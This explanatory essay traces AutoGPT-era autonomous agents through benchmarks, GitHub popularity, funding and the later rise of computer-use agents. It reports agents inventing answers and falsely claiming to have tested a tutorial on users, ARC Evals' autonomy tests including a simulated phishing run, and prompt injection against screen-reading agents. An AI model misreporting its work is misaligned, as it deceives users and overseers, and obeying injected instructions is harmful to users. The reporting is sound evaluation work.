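A short demonstration is an especially bad guide to how an agent will perform on long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
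| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that completes each step correctly 95 per cent of the time finishes most ten-step jobs, which is enough for a good demonstration video. On jobs of 50 steps, the number Xiao assumed for a small AutoGPT task, it fails about 12 times in 13. Raising the rate per step from 95 to 99 per cent is enough to make it succeed on most 50-step jobs.

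The obvious objection is that agents can correct their mistakes. If the agent repairs 80 per cent of its errors, only a fifth of the original 5 per cent remain:

```
effective error per step = 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01
success over 50 steps    = 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61
```

If agents repair all their errors, an agent with 95 per cent reliability per step does as well as one with 99 per cent, apart from the extra time and money it spends on repairs. The objection is sound, but it makes the outcome depend on how often agents repair their errors. That depends on whether anything reveals the errors, and nothing revealed the mistake when BabyAGI stored an invented UV index.

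Mistakes are not independent either, which can raise or lower the success rate. If an agent gets every step right on half of all tasks and 90 per cent of steps right on the other half, its average per step is still 95 per cent, but it finishes about half of all 50-step tasks instead of 8 per cent, because its errors are concentrated in tasks it would fail anyway. But one false "fact" early in a run can spoil many later steps that would otherwise have gone well. The formula helps explain why length matters, but it cannot predict how often a real agent will succeed, which has to be measured over complete runs.

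### Hands-on trials

Journalists and bloggers who wrote up their failures offset some of the bias toward sharing successful demonstrations. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI for a couple of weeks that spring and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job".

In the most successful session, the reviewer asked AutoGPT to build a website for Geek-in-Chief Designs, a web design company the reviewer had made up. The site needed a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy stating that the company did not collect or sell any user data. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, AutoGPT had produced all three pages as HTML files, and the run would have looked like a success in a video. But the privacy policy said the company might collect several types of personal information, and the home page praised a team of experienced developers, although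 the reviewer had not mentioned any staff.

In another session, the reviewer asked for a Windows tutorial. AutoGPT wrote a draft and proposed testing it on a sample group of users. The reviewer approved the step out of curiosity, and about ten seconds later the program reported that it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback. The text had barely changed. The tutorial confused the Windows 11 Start menu with Start11, another company's product, and put the Start button in the wrong corner of the screen.

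The reviewer asked BabyAGI to choose topics for five Windows tutorials and write them. It would list five topics, write the first tutorial, then replace the list and start again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps before. Its tutorials were somewhat more detailed and accurate than AutoGPT's, but it was worse at finishing and kept going until the reviewer stopped it.

Tom's Hardware put much of the blame on the agents' failure to ask questions, and claimed that users could not intervene until the end. That claim is too strong for AutoGPT, because the user could type a correction at any pause. But the reviewer is right that a human designer would have asked what the company did before starting to write about it.

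AutoGPT could also fail at much simpler tasks. The user who posted the transcript on longform.social asked it to plan a dinner party with three appetizers, two main courses, two desserts and a grocery list. The program searched for recipes, found an article and checked it for appetizers that were easy to prepare and could be made in advance, criteria it had generated itself. The article did not include this information, and the run got no further. A person would have picked three recipes from the article or opened another one.

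These trials give a better picture of a typical run than the videos on Twitter. But each consisted of only a few runs judged by one person, and a more experienced user might have written better goals. Measuring a success rate requires a larger set of tasks with answers fixed in advance.

### GAIA

In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) put 466 questions to people, language models and AutoGPT. A person can answer each one with some patience and, usually, a web browser. One of the easier questions is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90, and the person who wrote the question needed eight minutes to find it. A hard one requires starting from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and finding which member of the smaller-looking astronaut's training group spent the least time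 in space, and how many minutes that was.

Every question has one short correct answer, which a program compares with the agent's answer almost character by character, so an agent gets no credit for a sensible plan or a convincing report. The questions come in three levels. Level 1 usually needs at most one tool and five steps, Level 2 needs roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 can need any number of steps and tools.

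Two new people independently answered each question to check that it was clear. If people disagreed for any reason other than a simple slip, the researchers repaired or removed the question. The human score of 92 per cent comes from these checkers' answers to valid questions only, which makes it slightly too high, but not by enough to affect the comparison.

The table below gives the scores and average time per answer. The "All" column is an average of the three levels, weighted by number of questions.

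| | Level 1 (146) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All | Minutes, Level 1 | Minutes, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 5% | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
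| First page of a web search | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7.4 | – |

AutoGPT's loop, web access and memory gave it almost no advantage over a single call to GPT-4. It did better than GPT-4 on the test's easy questions but worse on those of medium difficulty, where it answered one of 245 correctly. It also took longer than a person at both levels, while plain GPT-4 replied in about ten seconds. One of the researchers, Craig Swift, worked for AutoGPT, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

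GPT-4's score more than tripled, to 15 per cent, when the researchers chose plugins for each question according to their best guess of what the task required. They describe the result as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with better and automatic tool selection. Because GPT-4 had a knowledgeable researcher's help, its score is not a fair target for AutoGPT, which had to choose its own tools. The two systems also had different tools available, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from who chose them.

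Sources disagree about whether AutoGPT beat plain GPT-4 on the GAIA benchmark, and the disagreement is due to chance. GAIA has a validation set of about 165 questions with public answers and a test set of about 300 with secret ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, has published validation results in which AutoGPT scored 4.85 per cent (eight correct answers) and GPT-4 scored 6.06 per cent (ten). GPT-3.5 also got eight. *MMAC-Copilot* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse order on the test set, with AutoGPT at 5 per cent (15 correct answers) and GPT-4 at 4 per cent (12).

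Across both sets, AutoGPT answered 23 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 22. With so few successes, a difference of two or three questions in either set could easily be luck. The comparison is also slightly unequal, because Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* shows only the best of the researchers' runs, while the paper gives GPT-4's average over three. Choosing the best of three runs is a mild form of the selection that made the Twitter videos misleading.

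The paper's text describes AutoGPT's results as disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 without plugins, but its table shows AutoGPT ahead at that level, by 14.4 per cent to 9.1. The table is probably right, since the separate validation and test scores give the same total, 21 correct answers out of 146. Those scores also include one correct Level 3 answer that the table omits, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

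GAIA also shows the limits of the p^n formula. An agent that got 95 per cent of steps right would complete between 60 and 77 per cent of tasks with five to ten steps. To match AutoGPT's one success in 245 at Level 2, it would have to fail at roughly half of all steps, which is too many to be rare errors adding up. On many questions, AutoGPT must have lacked something essential, such as a way to read a particular file or image, or gone wrong almost at once.

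Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4, including its prompts and settings, was partly to blame, and wrote that AutoGPT would need a new evaluation. Their result applies to one version of the program in autumn 2023. It also applies to only one kind of work, because no GAIA task requires an agent to post a comment, book a meeting or do anything else on a website beyond clicking. By June 2026, the top entry on GAIA's Hugging Face leaderboard had reached 93 per cent.

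### Shopping and household games

AutoGPT did much better in an earlier study. In June 2023, Yang, Yue and He adapted it to two simulated environments and compared it with smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically for each one (*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*). Those models had learned by imitating examples of good behaviour, while AutoGPT received only the goal, a description of the available actions and one to three examples of how to use them.

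The first environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million products taken from Amazon. A typical instruction is to buy an easy-to-install folding storage box made of faux leather, measuring 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres. The agent succeeds only if the product, its features, the chosen options and the price all match the instruction. The second, ALFWorld, is a text game set in a house, with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

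| | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |

The ALFWorld result is real evidence in AutoGPT's favour. With GPT-4, AutoGPT won 65 games to the trained model's 41, despite being allowed fewer steps (35 against 50). In WebShop, its lead was less than one purchase in 50, which shows only that the two were about equal. Matching a model built for the job is still respectable for a general program given a few examples.

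The trained WebShop model scored 57.7 points against 46.1 for AutoGPT with GPT-4 on a measure that gives partial credit for a nearly correct product, largely because it always bought something. AutoGPT made a purchase in only 68 per cent of tasks. Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that a real shopper may prefer no purchase to a wrong one, but only 35 per cent of AutoGPT's purchases were correct.

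Performance depended heavily on the model. With the same scaffold, GPT-4 won more than six times as many ALFWorld games as GPT-3.5. Vicuna, a free model, scored nothing in WebShop because it could not write its replies in the required format. AutoGPT's April version used GPT-3.5 by default, which may explain some of the gap between the best demonstrations and ordinary users' experience.

Yang and colleagues also tested AutoGPT with suggested actions from a model already trained for WebShop. They prompted the language model to treat the suggestions as a reference and use its own judgement. With five suggestions per step, GPT-4's success rate in WebShop rose from 24 to 32 per cent, higher than either system achieved alone. The suggestions had to be good, as random ones cut GPT-3.5's rate from 12 to 6 per cent.

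AutoGPT with GPT-4 won almost half its games in ALFWorld but answered only one in 245 of GAIA's Level 2 questions, because GAIA leaves far more to the agent. ALFWorld, a simulated house, offers a short list of possible actions, reports the result of each one and detects when the task is complete. In GAIA, the agent has the whole web to choose from and must decide for itself when it has the answer. Most of the uses people demonstrated in April, from prospecting to running a business, were more like GAIA. The ALFWorld result suggests that AutoGPT with GPT-4 had a modest capability in small, well-defined settings that researchers had set up in advance.

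### ARC Evals' twelve tasks

ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR, tested agents on tasks that looked more like real work. It wanted to know whether they could acquire money and computers, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four agents and gave each the same 12 tasks. Three ran on versions of GPT-4 and the fourth on Anthropic's Claude. All four used the same kind of agent loop as AutoGPT, though none was AutoGPT itself. The researchers aimed to roughly match the performance of the agents then available to the public.

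The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, or 19 per cent, and partly completed three more. All nine successes came from the four easiest tasks:

| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Search a computer's files for a password | 4 of 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 of 4 |
| Find a vote count on Wikipedia | 2 of 4 |
| List the ten most-read BBC articles | 1 of 4 |
| The eight other tasks together | 0 of 32 |

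One of the eight tasks that every agent failed resembled the sales prospecting that people had shown on Twitter. The agent had to identify two people who had joined a certain company in the past six months and find their email addresses. One agent issued an invalid command and gave up. Another got stuck in a loop while browsing, and a third lost track of its credentials and then also got stuck. The fourth returned an invented answer that could have passed for a success in a Twitter video.

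The most elaborate run was a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. It lasted more than a hundred actions and followed a sensible plan at first. But the agent researched a different person with the same name, wrote its message from that research, and made an unconvincing copy of a university login page. It ended in a loop, clicking on the wrong part of a web-hosting company's site. The agent could carry out many individual steps, and almost any of them would have looked competent in a clip.

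Kinniment and colleagues found that the agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message was informative. But the agents often misread the cause, for example by blaming their credentials when the fault was in the code. One agent ended up stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it did not complete. The researchers do not give a repair rate, but on the harder tasks the agents plainly repaired too few errors to finish.

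The human overseers gave the agents no hints about how to do the tasks. They did simulate the effects of some actions that would have been unsafe in the real world, work around faults in the browsing tool, and reword the model's replies when it refused to do something unethical. Most of these interventions helped the agents, so they cannot explain the low scores. A larger weakness is that each agent tried each task only once. The results show which tasks the agents could not do in those runs, but not how consistently they could do the easy ones.

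Other researchers found similar success rates on the web. WebArena, a set of working websites for testing agents, also appeared in 2023. Its best GPT-4 agent had a success rate of 10.59 per cent, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of such tests.

Kinniment and colleagues warned against treating their results as a limit on what the models could do. They thought better scaffolds might help, and expected that further training of existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if that training was not meant to do so. Their one piece of evidence about training was that the public version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version with nearly the same scaffold. But the earlier version also had a much shorter context window, so the extra training may not have been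 the only cause.

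## Popularity and use: how the wave rose and faded

AutoGPT drew a very large audience in April 2023, but the size of that audience does not show how many people ran the program, returned to it with new tasks, or spent money on it. Some may only have reacted to it, for example by sharing a post.

Users' spending on AutoGPT runs needs careful interpretation because the money went to OpenAI, not to AutoGPT's makers. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, quoted a disappointed commenter who said that the program "just wasted $10 of API access". That person paid to try AutoGPT but apparently did not want to do so again.

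### What a GitHub star measures

The usual evidence for AutoGPT's popularity is its number of GitHub stars, which users give by clicking a button on the project's page. Starring a project does not download or run its code. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked developers why they had recently starred a project. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5 per cent said they liked the project, 51.1 per cent wanted to find it again later, and 36.7 per cent were using it or had used it, with some giving more than one reason. A star therefore indicates attention but not necessarily use.

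If that share held for AutoGPT's first 100,000 stars, about 37,000 of the people who gave them had run the program. The real share was probably lower. Borges and Valente surveyed people who had starred projects among GitHub's 5,000 most popular, and half of those projects were more than three and a half years old, so people had plenty of time to try them before starring them. AutoGPT reached 100,000 stars within weeks, and running it took far more effort than starring it. However, people could run AutoGPT without starring it, so nobody can work out its number of users from its stars.

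The number of GitHub stars a project has can be a poor guide to how many people use it. According to Sequoia Capital, AutoGPT overtook the Python programming language in stars in spring 2023. But AutoGPT is written in Python, so everyone who ran it was also using Python, as were millions of people who had never heard of AutoGPT.

Stars still matter to a project's success. In the same survey, 73 per cent of developers said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Stars also seem to help a project onto GitHub's trending page, where more people see it. Early attention can therefore bring more attention before anyone knows whether the program works.

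### AutoGPT's stars from 2023 to 2026

Changelog Nightly (2023), a daily email listing the projects that gained the most stars, recorded AutoGPT's star count over the first fortnight. *AI agents in the wild* (Tizkova, 2023), a survey of the field for the developer-tools company E2B, gives a figure for June. Later totals come from Ecosyste.ms' *Significant-Gravitas / AutoGPT*, Trendshift's daily tracking page *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*, and a company profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

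| Date | Total stars | New stars per day since previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2023 | 2,104 | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 6 April 2023 | 13,366 | 2,800 | Changelog Nightly |
| 13 April 2023 | 50,278 | 5,300 | Changelog Nightly |
| 21 April 2023 | 100,000 | 6,200 | Sequoia Capital |
| 16 June 2023 | 140,000 | 700 | Tizkova |
| About April 2024 | 161,310 | 70 | Ecosyste.ms |
| August 2026 | 186,900 | 30 | AI Engineer |
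| 27 November 2026 | 188,200 | 13 | Trendshift |

The daily rates are averages, and the last three are approximate because two of the dates are.

Xiao wrote on 13 April that AutoGPT had collected 44,000 stars in "a mere seven days". The total is consistent with Changelog Nightly's counts of 35,559 on the evening of 12 April and 50,278 on the evening of 13 April. But AutoGPT already had more than 13,000 stars a week earlier, so the 44,000 came from about two weeks of public attention.

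The total kept rising after the excitement had passed because of what it counts:

```
total stars = all stars ever given − stars withdrawn
```

AutoGPT's 188,200 GitHub stars don't show whether people still use it. Users can remove a star, but someone who tried the program once and deleted it has little reason to. The total keeps growing as long as a few more people star the project each day, even if nobody runs it.

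The number of new stars per day is more informative. AutoGPT gained 11,969 on 13 April 2023, according to Changelog Nightly, and roughly three-quarters of its stars had arrived by mid-June 2023. In the 61 days to 27 November 2026 it gained 826, or about 14 a day, according to Trendshift. OpenAlternative, a directory of open-source software, reports a slower pace for autumn 2026: 105 new stars in 30 days, or 3.5 a day, on a total of 187,630. The totals for August and November fit Trendshift's rate better than OpenAlternative's.

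### Bought stars

Some projects buy their GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes a search for suspicious patterns in GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024. According to the paper, most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing phishing malware, though some promoted AI projects. The stars helped promote a repository for less than two months and then became a liability.

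There is no sign that AutoGPT's stars were fake. The surge in fake stars came in 2024, a year after AutoGPT's rise, and Brevis Research found no evidence of paid promotion. The stars also came with press coverage and thousands of tweets, which sellers of fake stars do not provide.

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a higher star count leads people to use a program. In May 2023, Shen and Sood chose 100 of 622 new Python packages at random, asked acquaintances to star all 100, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. By the end of this campaign, the median package with bought stars had 69 more stars than the median untreated package, and the median package with stars only from acquaintances had 19 more. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads or repository activity.

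Shen and Sood deliberately kept these packages' star counts too low to put them on the trending page, whereas AutoGPT topped it. The trending page and the press probably persuaded many people to try AutoGPT. The experiment only undermines the assumption that stars alone bring users.

### Signs of fading

Saying the wave faded could mean that the public lost interest, developers abandoned the code, users left or projects closed. Not all of these happened, and those that did happened at different times.

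Public interest fell first. On 12 April 2023 AutoGPT gained 6,870 stars, more than seven times as many as any other project in that day's Changelog Nightly, and Know Your Meme counted over 6,600 tweets about it. The tweet count covers only that day, but star rates show the decline. Between late April and mid-June AutoGPT gained stars at about a ninth of the pace of the week before 21 April, and by the following spring the rate had fallen by another nine-tenths.

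Some of this decline was normal. Borges and Valente had found in earlier work that projects tend to gain stars faster just after release than they do later. Growth would have slowed even if AutoGPT had worked well, so the slowdown shows that the novelty had worn off but is weak evidence of whether users were satisfied.

Some interest remained. Trendshift recorded AutoGPT on GitHub's trending lists on scattered days between October 2023 and August 2026, ranked third at best. In autumn 2026 the project never made Trendshift's own top 25, and the posts about it that Trendshift collected in those months were mostly lists of agent tools.

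AutoGPT's developers, however, kept working on the code. In the 61 days to 27 November 2026 they merged 1,412 pull requests (proposed changes to a program), or about 23 a day. The project gained only 826 stars in the same period, which suggests that few newcomers were noticing it. The merged changes do not show that people were using AutoGPT, since a company can pay for development whether or not anyone uses the result.

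Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI code and replaced it with a new program, but other developers had moved on much sooner. The owner of one copy on GitHub, *OldAIProjects/babyagi*, closed it on 18 April 2023, about two weeks after Nakajima released the code, and continued the work as a separate project, Agent-LLM. Someone who found only the closed copy could wrongly conclude that the project was dead.

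Good figures on users are rare. AutoGPT ran on people's own computers, so website logs could not be used to count its users. Chatterjee collected complaints from people who had tried it. One said it had completed none of the tasks they requested, and another loved the concept but called it a waste of money for now. These comments show that some people stopped after a trial, but Chatterjee was looking for evidence against the hype and did not estimate how many.

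AgentGPT offers better evidence of use because it ran on its makers' website. It had more than 100,000 daily users within a week, according to *After AgentGPT’s success, Reworkd pivots to web-scraping AI agents*, a summary from TechCrunch reposted on thenote.app. In *Reworkd Raises $1.25M in Pre-Seed Funding* (Shrestha, 2023), its makers, who had founded Reworkd, claimed over 500,000 users within weeks of the launch. A year later they put the figure at over a million.

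Like stars, these user totals don't measure repeated use. A person who opened AgentGPT once in April 2023 still counts toward the million. The daily user figure covers only the first week, so it can't show whether people came back after that. To measure repeated use, Reworkd would have had to publish how many of April's users were still running agents in a later month, such as June.

Reworkd's decision to build something else is more revealing than its totals. Shrestha wrote in July 2023 that the founders had quickly realised that a general-purpose agent tool "wasn't feasible with today's LLM capabilities". They had analysed millions of queries and were making more than 20 calls a day to customers. They would have had a strong commercial reason to continue if many people were returning to AgentGPT and willing to pay for it, so their change of direction suggests that too few were.

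### What investors wrote and paid for

Venture investors stayed interested for longer than the public did. In its April 2023 post, Sequoia Capital described autonomous agent technology as "just starting to get good". It listed three obstacles to wide adoption: poor execution, the cost of repeated calls to a model, and agents' failure to learn from earlier attempts. Sequoia ended the post by inviting founders to get in touch about what they were building.

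Sequoia's post is good evidence that investors were paying attention, but not that the programs worked. A venture firm has to meet founders before its competitors do, so it has reason to write about a field before the products work.

The known investments were fairly small. Reworkd announced $1.25 million on 18 July 2023, led by Panache Ventures and the start-up school Y Combinator. That month Parcha AI, founded by two former employees of the finance company Brex, closed a $5 million round about two months after its public launch. Mathews (2023), in *Former Brex duo raises $5 million for new, pre-revenue A.I. agent startup*, reported that Parcha intended to help financial technology teams grow. The largest investment was AutoGPT's $12 million, announced in October. Redpoint, a venture firm, says it invested in the company in that year's seed round.

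These three rounds total $18.25 million, less than a twentieth of the $415 million that Adept had raised by mid-April. They all came after the rush of new stars had slowed, so investors kept funding these companies even as public attention fell. But Reworkd had already given up on general-purpose agents when it announced its round, and Parcha was working on a particular industry, so their investors were backing teams and plans for narrower products. The AutoGPT round is the clearest example of investors backing the best-known name of the wave.

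None of these sums was income from customers. Parcha had no revenue when it raised its money, according to the headline of Mathews's article. Investors pay for the chance that a product will be valuable later, while a customer who renews a subscription has at least judged it worth the price now.

### What became of the projects

Tizkova's June 2023 survey covered 56 agent projects, about half of them open source, and reported that new companies were appearing almost every week. Coding assistants were the most common type, ahead of productivity assistants and general-purpose agents. Developers most often had trouble testing their agents and finding the step where a run had gone wrong. *AI Agents*, an early version of the list on GitHub, shows how loosely people used the word "agent". It includes AutoGPT and BabyAGI alongside the LangChain toolkit and a research paper on simulated characters.

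AutoGPT changed the most while keeping its name. According to AI Engineer, Richards and his backers formed a company around the project in 2023 and hired most of the people who maintained it. They first turned AutoGPT into a kit that others could use to build and test agents. A later README on the project's front page listed a rival program, evo.ninja, as the "Current Best Agent" after it won a competition that AutoGPT had organised.

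The company later built a platform for workflows. Users connect blocks that might call an AI model, send an email or choose between two branches, and the finished workflow can run daily or weekly. OpenAlternative lists prospect research, support tickets and competitor monitoring among the common uses. People can still describe a job in plain English and let the software assemble the agent, but they can then inspect and reuse its steps, which is much of what Xiao had found missing in April 2023.

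The company behind the platform also charges for hosted plans and for the use of agents, although people can run the software on their own machines without paying the company. AI Engineer gives no revenue or subscriber figures, so it does not show how many people pay. The original program is still available as AutoGPT Classic.

Reworkd moved further from its first product after its founders concluded from their calls that companies needed an easier way to collect data from large numbers of websites. Engineers usually write a separate script for each site and have to repair it whenever the site changes. Reworkd used language models to write and maintain these scripts, and people checked the results. The company announced another $2.75 million for this work from investors including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Paul Graham (Shrestha, 2024, *Reworkd Raises Seed Round, Bringing Total Funding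 to $4M+*).

The new product attracted a much smaller audience. Its page on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new software, shows 337 followers and one review. These figures show that little of AgentGPT's fame carried over to this useful but unglamorous tool. They do not mean that the product failed, because a service for companies that need web data can do well with a few hundred customers.

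Sources disagree about whether AgentGPT itself survived. IBM's *What is AgentGPT?* says that Reworkd "continues to maintain it" and offers free and paid versions. A banner on Reworkd's website, however, says the company will be "sunsetting the product" on 6 February 2025. The banner is stronger evidence than IBM's unsupported statement, but it does not name the product, so it shows only that Reworkd planned to close something. If the product is AgentGPT, IBM's explainer is out of date. If it is Reworkd's data service, the year in the banner looks wrong, because Product Hunt's *Srijan Subedi*, the profile of another co-founder, dates the service's launch on that site to March 2025.

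SuperAGI, another open-source agent framework, is also hard to classify. It has 17,800 stars and 2,300 forks (copies of the code made by other users), according to Trendshift, and its description still mentions "useful autonomous agents". None of this shows whether anyone is still developing the project, since it would all look the same if work had stopped two years earlier.

Two other names from 2023 were still current in autumn 2026. Lindy, which Tizkova had listed as a virtual personal assistant, appeared on OpenAlternative as a commercial competitor of AutoGPT. People also still recommended LangChain as a tool for building agents. Developers could use its components in many designs, so it had never depended on the success of one program.

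These cases do not show what share of the 56 projects in Tizkova's survey survived, because projects whose later history is easy to trace probably did better than the rest. Companies announce funding and new products, while a developer who loses interest in a weekend project usually writes nothing.

### Collapse or change of direction

robotscooking, in *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw*, a newsletter comparing AutoGPT with an agent that went viral later, calls it "a cautionary tale about the gap between demo and production". This is a fair description of AutoGPT's first form. The rush of attention ended within weeks, and AgentGPT's makers gave up on the general-purpose agent by July. AutoGPT's company eventually set aside the program that had made it famous.

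The opposing view is that the wave's people and code moved into narrower tools. There is good evidence that the people did, at least at two companies. AutoGPT's maintainers joined a company that was still changing its software daily in late 2026, and AgentGPT's founders spent at least the next year and a half working on web data. Both teams raised money after public interest had faded, so "collapse" does not describe what happened to these developers.

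There is less evidence that later projects reused the earlier code. Agent-LLM began as a copy of BabyAGI, but AutoGPT's platform is a separate product from AutoGPT Classic, and Nakajima's new BabyAGI is a different program from the one he archived. In its announcements of a new service for collecting web data, Reworkd didn't say whether the service used any of AgentGPT's code. AutoGPT and BabyAGI kept their names and GitHub repositories, including the stars given to the earlier programs. Most of AutoGPT's 188,200 stars date from before the workflow platform existed.

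## The return of agents: coding and computer use

Most people had abandoned AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023. In *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee starts from their failure and dates the return of agents to the second half of 2024, when companies began to release systems that could consistently complete complex, multi-step jobs. Some wrote software, some operated a computer with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and some searched the web for five to ten minutes before writing a report. The computer-use agents were not yet consistent, since the best of them in October 2024 failed about 85 per cent of the tasks in a standard test. But agents improved quickly after that, and either better models or better scaffolds could explain why.

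### One cycle of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent works from screenshots. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, explains the process with the example request "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop."

The developer first sets up a computer for the agent, usually a virtual one with a web browser, an office suite and a file manager. Anthropic provides only the model, as Willison noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) on the day the feature came out. The model never connects to the machine directly. A scaffold sends it the user's request and a list of 17 possible actions, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key and taking a screenshot.

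The model asks for a screenshot, and the scaffold takes one and sends it back as an image. The model then writes its next actions. In Anthropic's example, it opens the browser with a click and asks to see the result:

```
left_click    coordinate: [512, 742]
screenshot
```

The two numbers are a position in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot. If the scaffold had shrunk the screenshot to half its width and height, it would have to double both numbers and click at (1024, 1484) on the real screen. After the click, the scaffold takes a new screenshot and the cycle starts again. The model can also send several actions at once, such as clicking on the search box, typing "pictures of cats" and requesting a screenshot. If one fails, the scaffold skips the rest, because text typed after a missed click could end up in the wrong place.

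```
messages = [the user's request]
repeat at most 10 times:
    reply = model(messages, list of actions)
    if the reply contains no actions: stop
    for each action in the reply, in order:
        perform it on the virtual computer
        if it fails, skip the rest
    add the reply, the results and any screenshots to messages
```

This is an agent loop like AutoGPT's, but Anthropic's sample code sends the model the whole history of the run each time, whereas AutoGPT sometimes had room for only about 375 words of it. The loop stops at the developer's limit or when the model requests no more actions, so the model still judges whether the work is done. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to examine a screenshot after every step. BabyAGI made the same kind of mistake when it accepted a graph that did not exist,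 but it had no screenshot to check.

The actions have changed the most. Each of AutoGPT's twenty commands did a complete job, such as searching Google or posting a tweet, and a developer had to write a new command or plugin for each new service. Computer-use agents click and type, which are much smaller actions but work in any program with a window. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes a reversal from making tools fit the model to making the model fit the tools people already use. The agent that failed to open a tweet in Sequoia Capital's trial had no command for logging in. A computer-use agent can log in if the model recognises the login box and has a password. However, AutoGPT could also write and run Python, which could in principle control almost anything on a computer.

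AutoGPT could search the web with one command, but a computer-use agent has to open a browser, find the search box, click on it, type and look at the result. Each extra step is another chance for error. The model also works from a series of still pictures, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it can miss a notification that appears only briefly.

Reading the screen also exposes the agent to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or image for the model to follow. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that Claude sometimes obeys such text even when it conflicts with the user's instructions. The company has trained its models to resist these attacks and scans screenshots for them, but still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data.

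### From computer use to ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released computer use as a public test on 22 October 2024, along with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. In its announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the company called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and recommended that developers start with low-risk tasks.

To place clicks, the model had to learn to count pixels accurately. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no access to the internet. According to Anthropic, the model then learned to use other software surprisingly quickly and would retry a task when it met an obstacle. While the company was filming its launch videos, the model accidentally stopped one screen recording and lost the footage, and in another session it left a programming task to look at photographs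 of Yellowstone National Park.

Anthropic also published a success rate, which the makers of the April 2023 videos had not done. It used OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in web and desktop programs, with scripts that check the outcome. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives results for the standard limit of 15 steps and for a second run with up to 50:

| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | People |
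|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Office programs | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
| Everyday programs | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Professional programs | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Several programs together | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

The next-best system that worked from screenshots alone had scored just under 8 per cent. Claude did worst on office programs and on tasks that combined several programs, while people did about equally well on all types of task. The drop on operating-system tasks is probably noise, since the margin of error on the second figure runs from 22 to 61 per cent. Anthropic had also improved the prompt before the 50-step run, so the overall gain of seven points cannot all be credited to the extra steps. The gain does show that testers can raise a model's score without changing the model.

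OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms, place orders and book appointments. At first, only US subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan could use it. The model behind it combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At launch it scored 38.1 per cent on OSWorld and 58.1 per cent on WebArena, where the best GPT-4 agent of 2023 had scored 10.59 per cent. Anthropic's OSWorld score three months earlier was much lower than OpenAI's, but each company tested its own agent, and different limits on the number of steps could explain part of the gap.

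Operator asked for confirmation before it submitted an order or sent an email. Early testers found that they also had to step in when it got stuck, and that it sometimes gave wrong answers. Some websites blocked it. In practice, Operator was closer to AutoGPT's default mode, in which a person approved steps, than to its continuous mode.

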